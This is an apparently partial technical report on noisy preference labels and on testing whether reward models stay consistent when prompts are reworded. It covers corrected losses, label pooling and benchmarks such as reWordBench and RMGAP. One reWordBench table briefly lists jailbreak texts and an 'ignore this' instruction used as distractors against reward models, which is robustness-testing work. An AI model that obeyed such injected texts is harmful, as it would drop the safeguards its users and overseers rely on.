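Averaging out noise means collecting more labels per pair or using a training method that allows for errors. Removing the most inconsistent annotators may cost less, but it can change the result. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. The link between consistency and higher harm ratings may partly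 come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, the remaining annotators no longer represent the original group.

Persistent disagreement may call for separate scores for different groups or people, because a single score can hide a minority's strong objection. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90 percent of users score one response at 0.5 and another at 1. The other 10 percent find the second response offensive and score the two at 0.5 and −10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 56 percent of labels favor the second response, although its average score is −0.1 and the first response's is 0.5.

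Repeat labels might not reveal the problem either. Persistent disagreement in this example is about 0.14, because most users' preference is so weak that their labels are nearly random. Saravanan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.15 in their simulations, so their rule would treat this disagreement as noise and follow the majority's preference. A developer should therefore set a lower threshold where a response could seriously offend or harm a minority.

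Another option is to give each response a distribution of scores. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predicted strong preferences even for pairs that divided annotators. Their own models, which predict a distribution, were better at telling divisive pairs from pairs with broad agreement. But Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that pairwise labels alone can't determine both the average and the spread when scores follow a normal distribution. The chance that annotators prefer response 1 to response 2 is then

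Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r is a response's average score and s is its standard deviation. Doubling every r and every s leaves this unchanged.

Fang and colleagues solve the problem with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and above a high one. In their experiments, these labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the resulting spread partly reflects how those models rate responses. Even an accurate spread would not show whether different people disagree or the same people keep changing their minds, because distinguishing the two requires repeated labels from the same people.

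Annotators can disagree consistently for reasons other than their values. One may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each will label consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the remedy here is clearer instructions. An annotator who can't follow a proof will also probably miss the same error twice. The developer should then ask someone who can follow it rather than train a reward model on the mistake.

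When annotators have no preference because the responses are equally good, the developer can record a tie. But a tie would be misleading if the better response depends on something the prompt leaves out, such as whether the person asking about disk space has used Linux before. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate options for "equally good" and "can't compare" can distinguish these cases, which a single "no preference" option can't do.

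When a prompt leaves out something important, the best response may be a clarifying question, but reward models and automated judges don't necessarily score it highly. Zhang and colleagues found cases where language models used as judges unfairly marked down a system for asking the user to clarify an ambiguous prompt. A developer who wants a language model to ask such questions should check that the reward model doesn't score them below a confident guess.

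## Setting a standard that noisy labels can support

Even when two prompts are perfectly equivalent, annotators' labels under them will differ somewhat. A developer who wants a reward model to treat the prompts alike has to decide which of these differences the model should learn and which it should ignore. That decision depends on the kind of noise in the labels and the number of labels. The shares and error rates in the calculations below are invented for illustration.

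### How noise affects rankings and score gaps

Suppose 70 percent of annotators would choose "Dolphin and shark." over the list of sharks, whales and dolphins, whether the prompt says "Name" or "Identify". The developer collects three labels under each wording and keeps the majority choice. The majority favors the short response 78 percent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majorities under the two wordings conflict 34 percent of the time (2 × 0.784 × 0.216). Even with 21 labels per wording, they conflict 5 percent of the time. A reward model would be right to rank the responses the same way under both wordings, but it would then contradict one of the majorities whenever they conflicted.

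Estimating score gaps takes far more labels. If 70 percent of labels favor one response, the corresponding score gap is 0.85. With 100 labels per wording, the estimated gaps under the two wordings will typically differ by about 0.3 through chance alone.

Collecting more labels reduces this sampling error but doesn't remove mistakes in the labels. Suppose 80 percent of annotators truly prefer the short response under both wordings. All annotators record the wrong choice at random 10 percent of the time under "Name" and 30 percent of the time under "Identify", perhaps because they were tired by the second batch. The short response then gets 74 percent of the labels under "Name" (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 62 percent under "Identify" (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The Bradley–Terry model fits gaps of 1.05 and 0.49, although the true gap is 1.39 in both cases.

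The order survives this kind of noise. Random flips at a rate of ε turn a true share p into

1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2),

which stays on the same side of 50 percent as long as ε is below one half. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves a related result for classifiers. Given unlimited data, they can still learn to make the best possible predictions if flips are equally common in every direction and not too frequent.

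Errors that mostly favor one response do more damage. Suppose 60 percent of annotators truly prefer the short response, but 30 percent of those choose the list anyway because it looks more thorough, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. The short response gets only 42 percent of the labels (0.6 × 0.7) and loses. If annotators make this mistake when the prompt says "Identify" but not when it says "Name", the labels show a ranking flip that doesn't exist in their real preferences. If they make it with both prompts, the labels consistently favor the list even though most annotators prefer the short response.

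*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that many one-sided errors still preserve the order of items from least to most likely to have a given label. This is little help here, because a pair can keep its place in that order and still get the wrong winner. If 30 percent of the labels that should go to the short response go to the other response instead, a pair in which the short response's true share is 80 percent drops to 56 percent, and a pair at 60 percent drops to 42 percent. The two pairs stay in the same order, but the short response now loses the second.

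The same problem limits a theorem by Sun and colleagues, who want reward models trained only to get the order right. They prove that if a model matches the order in noisy labels, it will, with high probability, also match the true order. But the proof assumes labels tend to agree with the true scores, and one-sided errors can break this assumption for close pairs.

The less consistent annotators in PluriHarms gave lower harm ratings, which suggests that real errors can lean one way. Ghafouri and colleagues could not use demographic, ideological or psychological traits to predict who would be inconsistent, so a developer probably can't avoid the problem by recruiting different people.

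Of the four standards, equal order is the strictest that labels alone can support when flips are random but their rates are unknown. Developers may still train for equal score gaps if they have other reasons to treat the prompts as equivalent. But the labels may never confirm that the gaps are equal, and a difference between the estimated gaps doesn't show that the true gaps differ.

### Correcting for random flips

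If the developer knows how often labels flip, the training loss can allow for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive such a loss for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They show that it works for reward models too. Write ℓ(z) for the ordinary loss −log σ(z), and d for the score gap in favor of the response that the label marks as chosen. The corrected loss is

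[(1 − ε) · ℓ(d) − ε · ℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

The subtracted term is based on the loss the opposite label would have given. Suppose an annotator prefers A, the reward model's gap in favor of A is 1.0, and 20 percent of labels flip. A clean label would give a loss of 0.31. Under the corrected loss, a correct label gives −0.02 and a flipped one gives 1.65, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as for a clean label. The effect of the flips cancels out on average, but not necessarily in a particular small sample.

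With many labels, this loss turns an observed share q into a fitted probability of (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε). If 68 percent of labels favor A and the flip rate is 20 percent, the fitted probability is 80 percent. Label smoothing, an older remedy, adds the ε term to the loss instead of subtracting it and doesn't divide by 1 − 2ε. In this example it gives 61 percent, which makes the reward model more cautious but moves it further from the true share.

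Chowdhury and colleagues tested both remedies by training reward models to favor positive movie reviews, after flipping 40 percent of the labels at random. They then trained language models against these reward models and used a separate classifier to measure how positive the outputs were. The average score was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the corrected loss, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. This is a favorable test because the labels were flipped at random and at a single rate, which matches the method's assumptions.

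The correction also needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound under which reaching a given level of performance takes about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would without noise. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20 percent, and 25 times as many at 40 percent.

Using one rate for the whole dataset can make a reward model less consistent. In the earlier example, annotators flipped 10 percent of labels under one wording and 30 percent under the other. Correcting both at the average rate of 20 percent gives

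(0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 90 percent and (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 70 percent,

when the true share is 80 percent under both. The corresponding score gaps are 2.20 and 0.85. They now differ by 1.35, whereas the uncorrected gaps differed by only 0.56. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the rate is known and suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. That still gives a single rate.

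Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip rate for each pair of responses. Correcting for the true flip rates of 10 and 30 percent would give 80 percent for both wordings in the example. Those rates are hard to find because a 62 percent share could come from a true share of 80 percent with 30 percent flips, 70 percent with 20 percent flips, or 62 percent with no flips. The labels for that pair fit all three cases equally well, so Xu and colleagues predict the flip rate from the lengths of the responses, how improbable they are under a language model, and their implicit scores under the model being trained.

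These features stay the same when the two responses swap places, so the estimated flip rate can't depend on which response won. The method therefore can't represent annotators who wrongly favor the longer response. It also trains toward the opposite label when it estimates a flip rate above one half, which is risky if the original label was an unusual but sincere choice.

### Pooling labels across wordings

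Combining the labels from equivalent prompts is a simpler solution to uneven flip rates, because the developer needs to know only the average rate. If the two wordings have equal numbers of labels, the combined share in the example is 68 percent, and correcting for the average flip rate of 20 percent gives exactly 80 percent.

Pooling can help even if the prompts are not quite equivalent. Suppose there are no flips, but the true share preferring A is 80 percent under one wording and 60 percent under the other. The developer has n labels for each. Estimating the two shares separately gives an average squared error of

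(0.16 + 0.24) / 2n = 0.20 / n,

where 0.16 and 0.24 are the variances of a single label under the two wordings. Pooling gives one estimate, centered on 70 percent, for both. It is off by 10 percentage points on average in each case, but it has half the sampling variance because it uses twice as many labels:

0.01 + 0.10 / n.

The two errors are equal at n = 10 labels per wording. Pooling is more accurate with fewer labels, even though it assumes something false, and separate estimates are more accurate with more.

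A compromise does better than either. In this example, the best weighted average gives a weight of n / (n + 10) to the wording's own share and the rest to the pooled share. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points:

| Labels per wording | Separate estimates | Full pooling | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.8 | 20.8 | 20.3 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 12.2 |
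| 30 | 8.2 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 4.4 |

The right amount of enforced consistency therefore depends on the number of labels as well as on how similar the prompts are. Full pooling would beat separate estimates up to about 41 labels per wording if the true shares were 75 and 65 percent, and up to about 167 if they were 72.5 and 67.5 percent. Preference datasets usually have only a few labels per pair, so a developer can often justify treating near-equivalent prompts as equivalent. A training penalty for inconsistent scores has a similar effect to partial pooling, which is a reason to weaken it as labels accumulate.

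This calculation measures errors in the predicted share, but pooling can also make the reward model rank the responses wrongly. For example, the true shares might be 80 percent for an expert's question and 40 percent for a novice's. The pooled share would then be 60 percent, and the model would rank the responses wrongly for the novice's question no matter how many labels the developer collected. A developer who mainly cares about rankings should pool less readily when the responses are close or when the wording gives information about the user.

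The true difference between two wordings is unknown in practice. A developer can estimate its typical size for a kind of rewording, such as swapping synonyms, by collecting many labels on a small sample of prompts. That estimate then determines how strongly to pool labels across wordings for the remaining prompts.

Pooling has been used for other kinds of labels. *Neighborhood-based Pooling for Population-level Label Distribution Learning* (2020) addresses datasets with too few annotations per item to show how opinion divides. It groups items and gives each one the group's combined label distribution. Earlier work in this line grouped items with similar labels, which would be a mistake for reworded prompts. When equivalent prompts have only a few labels each, those labels can differ widely by chance, and the prompts where this happens are the ones that most need pooling. The developer should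 decide from the wording which prompts belong together, before looking at the labels.

### Estimates of noise in public datasets

A developer who wants to correct for noise might start with a published estimate of how much there is. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give estimates for five public datasets:

| Dataset | Who labeled it | Samples | Share flagged as possible noise |
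|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues got these figures from Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a classifier's predictions and flags labels that look improbable. They note that a flag marks only a potential error. The classifier may be wrong, and even a perfect classifier's predictions would differ from many sincere labels. For example, if 73 percent of annotators prefer A, the best prediction is A, and 27 percent of labels differ from it without anyone making a mistake.

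The two largest figures probably have another cause. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's conversation dataset, has 160,800 training pairs, and 321,600 is exactly twice that, which suggests that Pan and colleagues treated each response as a separate sample, labeled good if the annotator chose it and bad otherwise. But a preference label shows only that one response beat the other. Suppose one pair has responses of quality 2 and 1, another has responses of quality 5 and 4, and the annotators correctly choose the 2 and the 5. A classifier that calls everything above 3 good would flag the chosen 2 and the rejected 4, so half of the samples would look mislabeled even though every preference was right.

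The low figures don't prove that the labels are reliable either. Cleanlab flags labels that are hard to predict, so it can miss errors that follow a pattern. If the language model that labeled UltraFeedback always favors confident wording, a classifier can learn the same bias and predict those labels well.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a different method and got much higher estimates for some of the same datasets. A separate reward model agreed with the preference label in only 70 to 80 percent of samples from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. The remaining 20 to 30 percent includes wrong labels, but also reward model mistakes and pairs of nearly identical responses. A developer could not safely use either this figure or the share that Cleanlab flags as the flip rate in the corrected loss.

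Methods that remove suspicious labels or give them less weight have to rely on similar evidence. *RE-PO* (2025) assigns each label a confidence score and reduces the influence of doubtful labels. In one example from UltraFeedback, the prompt asks for only a single number from 1 to 14. The response labeled as preferred starts with the right number, then adds a long series of unrelated problems and solutions, many of them wrong. The method gives this label a confidence of about 0.04, which most people would accept.

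Pan and colleagues instead drop labels that conflict with those of similar texts. When they flipped 20 percent of the training labels in HelpSteer, their reward model explained 31 percent of the variation in the clean test labels, compared with 9 percent under ordinary training. But the method assumes that texts close together in an encoder's representation deserve similar scores. That assumption can fail for prompts like the two about primary colors in Shen and colleagues' benchmark, where changing one word changes the right answer. Dropping conflicting labels there would remove the evidence the reward model needs to learn that the change matters.

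### Searching for contradictory labels

Another way to find errors is to look for similar prompts with labels that seem incompatible, then check each case. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) did this for HelpSteer2 in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, starting with 8,433 responses with the highest helpfulness rating. For each response, they found the 15 records with the most similar prompts. They measured how well a language model predicted the response, first without an example and then with one of these neighbors as the example. A good example should usually make similar good responses easier to predict, so they flagged 344 responses that, as examples, made their neighbors unusually hard to predict.

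For each flagged response, they searched for a similar response to a similar prompt with a rating below 2, which gave 70 pairs. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether the two responses had the same flaw despite their opposite ratings. It confirmed a shared flaw in 18 of the 70 pairs (26 percent). It also judged 70 comparable pairs chosen at random from responses the method had not flagged, and confirmed a shared flaw in 4 (6 percent).

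The search is therefore much better than random checking, but about three-quarters of the pairs it found were not confirmed contradictions. Deleting every flagged record without review would remove many good labels. The confirmed cases also depend on a language model's judgment, although they included fairly clear errors such as invented citations and wrong calendar dates.

Song and colleagues ran a similar search on HH-RLHF, where flagged pairs were confirmed 2.2 times as often as random pairs. Repairing or removing flagged training labels raised accuracy on the test set by only 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. The gain was 3.1 to 3.5 points on test pairs whose labels the search had reversed, but this partly measures agreement with the search itself. They protected records with few close neighbors from deletion, since a label on a rare kind of prompt may look odd just because nothing else in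 the dataset resembles it.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who contradicted themselves by rating similar prompts at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found such contradictions in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent). The typical annotator was inconsistent on more than half of their own similar pairs in PRISM and about a third in PluriHarms, so the problem isn't limited to a few careless people.

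The PluriHarms figure is a poor estimate of error, however. The 673 cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs, so different ratings could be correct there. In the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29 percent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. That is closer to a measure of inconsistency, but it still depends on whether the prompts were equivalent.

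### Labels that record more than a winner

Some conflicts between labels arise only because the developer reduces several judgments to one winner. If 70 percent of people prefer A, the majority of three annotators will favor A 78 percent of the time. A reward model trained on many such majorities learns a reward gap of about 1.29 instead of 0.85, which overstates how much people agree.

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each response. If two of three annotators chose A, the loss is two-thirds of the loss for a label favoring A plus one-third of the loss for a label favoring B. Soft labels from three annotators still vary a lot, but they average 70 percent, so they don't exaggerate the preference. If annotators split 2–1 under one wording and 1–2 under the other, soft labels also push the reward model's preferences under the two wordings apart less strongly than opposite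 majority labels would.

Soft labels still don't show why annotators disagreed. Fang and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent the disagreement only as a smaller score gap.

Predicting a variance as well as an average score, as they propose, changes what consistency means. Suppose A's average score is 1.0 higher than B's under both wordings. If the standard deviation of each score is 1 under the first wording, 76 percent of people prefer A. If it is 2 under the second, perhaps because that prompt is more ambiguous, only 64 percent do. A developer may reasonably accept this difference in preference probability when the average gap is the same.

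Annotators can also say how strongly they prefer a response. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a common approach that assigns a fixed probability to each rating, such as 95 percent for "significantly better" and 65 percent for "negligibly better". These probabilities are guesses, and they determine the score gaps the reward model learns. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they imply gaps of 2.94 and 0.62.

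Afsharrad and colleagues instead use the data to learn thresholds that divide the range of score gaps into levels of preference, including a middle level for responses that are about equal. On new data, their models predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85 percent of the time. A developer could use the middle level to set a tolerance for rewordings. If a rewording moves the score gap from 0.1 to −0.1 and both values fall within the middle level, the ranking flip hardly matters.

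Asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger gives more direct evidence about score gaps. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose such labels. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then

r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D).

Because the two preferences can concern different prompts, a developer could show annotators the same two responses under "Name" and under "Identify" and ask whether they prefer the short response more strongly under one of them. This would test whether the gaps are equal without inferring their size from how often annotators make mistakes.

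It is not yet clear how well people can make such comparisons. Chittepu and colleagues used labels derived from language models' existing ratings and labels from a language model acting as annotator. With one way of choosing the comparisons, language models trained on the derived labels were about 8 percentage points more accurate at picking the better response than the nearest alternative. With the annotator model's labels, the researchers tested a different way of choosing comparisons, which improved the text that the trained models wrote but not their accuracy at picking the better response.

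## Testing a reward model with reworded prompts

The basic test is to have the reward model score the same responses under each of several equivalent prompts and see what changes. Many published tests also reword the responses, or report only how far accuracy fell. Either choice can make an inconsistent reward model look consistent.

### Rewording the prompt, the responses and both

The developer needs four sets of scores for each pair of responses. The table gives invented scores for the ocean example, with rewordings from reWordBench. reWordBench changes the short response to "Shark and dolphin." and the list to a longer sentence that starts "The ocean is home to a variety of creatures".

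| Prompt | Responses | Score of the short response | Score of the list | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Reworded | Original | 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Original | Reworded | 1.7 | −0.2 | 1.9 |
| Reworded | Reworded | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Rewording only the prompt reverses the ranking, while rewording only the responses widens the gap. When the developer rewords both, the two effects partly cancel and the short response stays ahead. Someone who compared only the top and bottom rows would see the same ranking in both and miss the effect of rewording the prompt.

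In this table the two effects add up (−1.5 and +0.9 make −0.6), but they don't have to. Suppose a reward model favors responses that repeat words from the prompt. Changing "ocean" to "sea" in the prompt alone breaks the match with a response that says "ocean", and so does changing it in the response alone. Changing it in both keeps the match, so the combined test would show nothing wrong.

For each rewording, the developer should record the change in the average score, the change in the gap and whether the ranking flipped. In this example, changing only the prompt moves the average score of the two responses from 0.90 to 0.85 but reduces the gap by 1.5, so a check on the average alone would have missed the flip. Recording the original gap also helps, because a pair that flips from 0.05 to −0.05 is nearly tied under both wordings. A developer might therefore count flips separately for pairs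 with an original gap above 0.4, where the Bradley–Terry model predicts that at least 60 percent of annotators agree.

Adding prompts usually improves the estimate of the flip rate more than adding rewordings of each prompt. If the true flip rate is 5 percent, 400 unrelated prompts with one rewording each give an estimate with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Forty prompts with ten rewordings each also make 400 comparisons. But if some prompts flip under every rewording and the rest never do, the standard error is about 3.4 points, because the comparisons provide only 40 independent results.

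### What a drop in accuracy leaves out

Most benchmarks measure how often a reward model ranks the better response first, before and after a change, and report the difference. Write b for the share of pairs that go from right to wrong, and c for the share that go from wrong to right. Then

drop in accuracy = b − c

flip rate = b + c.

Suppose a reward model ranks 90 percent of 1,000 pairs correctly both before and after a rewording, so the reported drop in accuracy is zero. If it gets the same 100 pairs wrong both times, no rankings have flipped, but if it gets a completely different 100 wrong after the rewording, 200 rankings (20 percent) have flipped.

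The flip rate is at least as large as the fall in accuracy, but it can be larger. If accuracy goes from 90 to 76 percent, the flip rate is at least 14 percent and could be as high as 34 percent, if the 10 percent that were wrong before and the 24 percent that were wrong after don't overlap.

Rises in accuracy are even more misleading. In one test, Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" after every line of code in both responses, which gives no reason to prefer either. The accuracy of one reward model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, rose from 70 to 91 percent. This looks like a success in a table of accuracy drops, and it would offset a failure elsewhere in an average, even though the comments flipped at least 21 percent of the rankings.

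Accuracy is still worth reporting, since a flip rate doesn't show which of the two rankings was right. Reporting b and c separately gives both measures. But counting flips needs no preference labels, so a developer can do it on the prompts that users send.

### Comparing rewordings with exact repeats

A conventional reward model returns the same score for the same input, apart from tiny numerical differences, but a language model acting as a judge may not. The judge therefore needs the same check against exact repeats as a human annotator. If it prefers A 80 percent of the time, two of its verdicts on an identical input will differ 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Almost all of a 35 percent flip rate across rewordings would then be noise.

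Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, measured this baseline. They studied judges that rate travel plans for groups of two, three, five or eight people whose wishes conflict. They took 60 plans of high, medium or low quality and made 55 versions of each, for example by paraphrasing it, changing its formatting or discussing the travelers in a different order. The itinerary itself stayed the same. They also had each judge score the unchanged plan five times. Their measure is the ratio

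variance of scores across rewordings / variance of scores across exact repeats.

If the judge scores each version once, the numerator of this ratio includes random variation as well as any effect of wording. A ratio of 1 therefore means that wording has no effect, and a ratio of 2 means that half of the variance across rewordings comes from wording.

For high- and medium-quality plans for eight people, score variance was 2.64 times as high across rewordings as across repeats, so wording accounts for about 62 percent of the variance across rewordings. The standard deviation was about 1.6 times as high. Changes in how the plan discussed the travelers, such as the order it covered them in, became more disruptive as the group grew, while formatting changes did not.

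The three judges differed widely, which the average does not show. Gemini-3-Flash gave the same score on every repeat, so its ratio is infinite, and including its zeros raises the combined ratio. For the other two judges together, the published variances give a ratio of about 1.5. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on medium-quality plans, the ratio was 1.01, so its scores varied a lot but the wording had no visible effect on them. These single-judge figures are rough because each is based on about five plans. Two of the three judges varied between repeats even though Zheng and colleagues had set all three to pick the most probable next word at every step, which many developers assume removes randomness.

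The study reworded responses and kept the request fixed, so its results don't measure the effect of rewording prompts. The same method can test this directly. A developer would score one plan under several wordings of the request, then compare the variance in those scores with the variance from scoring a single wording repeatedly.

An infinite ratio is not much use, and every conventional reward model has one as soon as a rewording moves its score at all. A better yardstick for these models is how far apart the scores of different responses are. Zheng and colleagues derive a formula for this in group relative policy optimization, where the training signal for a response depends on whether it scores above or below its group's average. Let V be the variance of the true scores within the group, N the variance of the judge's errors, and G the number of responses. If the errors are independent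 and follow a normal distribution, a response one standard deviation above the group's average gets a positive signal with probability

Φ(√(V/N) / √(1 − 1/G)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With eight responses, that is 98 percent if the true variance is four times the error variance, 86 percent if they are equal and 70 percent if it is a quarter as large.

To apply this to reworded prompts, a developer can score one fixed group of responses under several wordings and subtract each wording's average score, since a prompt offset has no effect on this kind of training. The variation that remains in each response's score is the error that matters. (The correction for G then drops out, because subtracting the average has already made it.)

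### Testing whether confidence falls

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical test to assess whether a change seen on a few hundred prompts would also appear on others. For each pair of responses, it computes the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model assigns to the better response, before and after a change to the input. The fall in confidence is the first probability minus the second. In the ocean example, rewording the prompt lowers this probability from 73 to 38 percent, a fall of 35 points.

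They then test whether the average fall is larger than chance would produce. If a change had no systematic effect, a 35-point fall would be as likely as a 35-point rise. So a program gives every difference a random sign, recomputes the test statistic and repeats this many times. If k of the B repetitions give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1) / (B + 1). This test doesn't require the differences to be normally distributed.

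Zang and colleagues audited 26 models with 10 kinds of change. That makes 260 tests on each set of prompts. At the usual 5 percent level, about 13 would look significant even if no change had any effect. They therefore used a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. Their version sets a looser threshold for groups of tests in which real effects seem common.

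On chat prompts, they report that 21 of the 26 models failed. In their detailed results, confidence fell significantly in 22 models after at least one change to the responses, and in 15 after at least one change to the prompt. Replacing words in the responses with synonyms lowered confidence significantly in 20 models. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model in the Rufus-Air recipe, none of the five prompt changes lowered confidence significantly, but synonyms in the responses did.

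These results don't show that reward models cope well with reworded prompts, because none of the five prompt changes reworded anything. The changes added spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, typing errors, or emphasis such as quotation marks. Among the changes to responses, translation into another language caused the most widespread falls, but that result is hard to interpret. Two answers to an English question are both poor if they are in another language, so a smaller gap between their scores may be correct.

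The test also detects only a fall in average confidence. If a rewording raises confidence by 20 points on half the pairs and lowers it by 20 on the other half, the average change is zero and the test will detect nothing, however many rankings flip. Zang and colleagues report an effect size next to each p-value, but it is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls, so it depends on how uniform the fall is as well as how big. An average fall of 10 points with a standard deviation of 40 has an effect size of 0.25, while a far less damaging average fall of 1 point with a standard deviation of 1 has an effect size of 1.0. A developer who uses this method should also report the flip rate and the average absolute change in confidence.

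Zang and colleagues also tested whether their risk measure predicts anything about training. They chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and used each to train two language models, one under ordinary conditions and one with altered prompts and responses. GPT-5 then compared the two. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk and how well the second language model did was −0.881. However, choosing reward models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation easy to get. If all five low-risk models beat all five high-risk ones and the order within each group were random, the correlation would still be about −0.76 on average. The experiment supports a difference between low-risk and high-risk reward models, but it is much weaker evidence for finer distinctions.

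### What reWordBench shows

Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench and measured the accuracy of ten reward models before and after. Seven were classifiers, which return a score directly, and three were generative models, which read both responses and name the better one. The table shows some of the transformations. Each range runs from the least affected model to the most affected, and a negative figure means accuracy rose.

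| Transformation | What changes | Kind of change | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by a language model | Prompt and responses | Rewording | About 8 to 16 |
| Letters replaced by neighboring keys | Prompt and responses | Typos | −6 to 17 |
| Ten quotation marks at each end | Prompt and responses | Formatting | −4 to 2 |
| Every letter shifted 13 places in the alphabet | Prompt | Encoding | 5 to 64 |
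| Better response placed before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | Prompt | Distractor | 3 to 43 |
| One of four "jailbreak" texts that urge the model to drop its rules | Prompt | Distractor | 1 to 79 |
| "# bad" after each line of the better code, "# good" after each line of the worse | Responses | Distractor | 35 to 86 |
| Answer formats swapped in math problems | Responses | Formatting | −1 to 23 |

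The large drops come from distractors and encodings, which have little to do with equivalent prompts. A reward model that can't decode a cipher can't interpret the prompt, and few users write in cipher. A jailbreak changes the request by asking for an answer without the usual limits. Refusing may still be the better response, and one generative model's drop from 91 to 12 percent on this test is alarming, but it is a safety failure rather than an inconsistency between equivalent prompts.

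Wu and colleagues replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as the Latin "e" with the Cyrillic "е", and one classifier's accuracy fell from 90 to 51 percent. No reader could see the difference, so the meaning has certainly stayed the same. But a developer can fix most of this problem without changing the reward model, by converting such characters back before scoring.

The best-known result is for math. In every math pair in RewardBench, the correct response puts its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one puts it after a heading that reads "# Answer". Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning or answers. The accuracy of one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, fell from above 95 percent to 73 percent. It had apparently learned to recognize the box as well as the mathematics, so its original accuracy overstated its ability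 to judge a solution. But this was the largest fall among the ten models, and another classifier's accuracy rose by a point.

Wu and colleagues also found that the most accurate classifier on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations. They take this as evidence that RewardBench may not rank reward models reliably. The point is fair, but the top classifiers were already nearly tied. On the full set of pairs, three of the seven scored 92 percent and a fourth scored 91, so a very small change in scores could put a different model first.

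Of the transformations, paraphrase is closest to what a developer with equivalent prompts needs, and the accuracy loss of 8 to 16 points is substantial. But Wu and colleagues reworded the prompt and both responses together, as in the bottom row of the ocean table. The loss could come from the reworded prompts, the reworded responses or paraphrases that changed the meaning, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish between these causes. Only the ciphers, distractors and jailbreaks leave the responses unchanged. reWordBench is therefore good evidence that reward models are fragile in general, but weak evidence about how they handle reworded prompts.

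### RMGAP and prompts with fixed responses

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) ran the test that reWordBench lacks. They started from 1,097 tasks and had language models write four responses to each, in clearly different styles. For each response, a language model then wrote a prompt that made that response the most suitable of the four. In a task about defining armed robbery, the prompt for a terse, formal definition comes from someone drafting legal documents, and the prompt for a long, casual explanation comes from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. A language model also paraphrased each prompt twice, giving three equivalent prompts for each preference and 13,164 prompts in all.

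The four responses are the same for all three wordings, so any change in a conventional reward model's ranking must come from the prompt. Zhou and Li call a reward model consistent on a group of three prompts if it ranks the responses in the same order each time. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a model that ranked them at random for each prompt would be consistent on about one group in 576.

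| Model | Picks the more suitable of two responses | Same order under all three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (conventional reward model) | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four responses at once | 69.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four responses at once | 67.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each response separately | 58.1% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each response separately | 52.5% | 42.3% |

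Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the most accurate of the 24 models, ranked the four responses differently across the three wordings in 42 percent of the groups. Four responses make six pairs, and the ranking changes if even one pair flips, so at least 7 percent of pairs (42 divided by 6) must have flipped. If pairs flipped independently, the figure would be about 9 percent.

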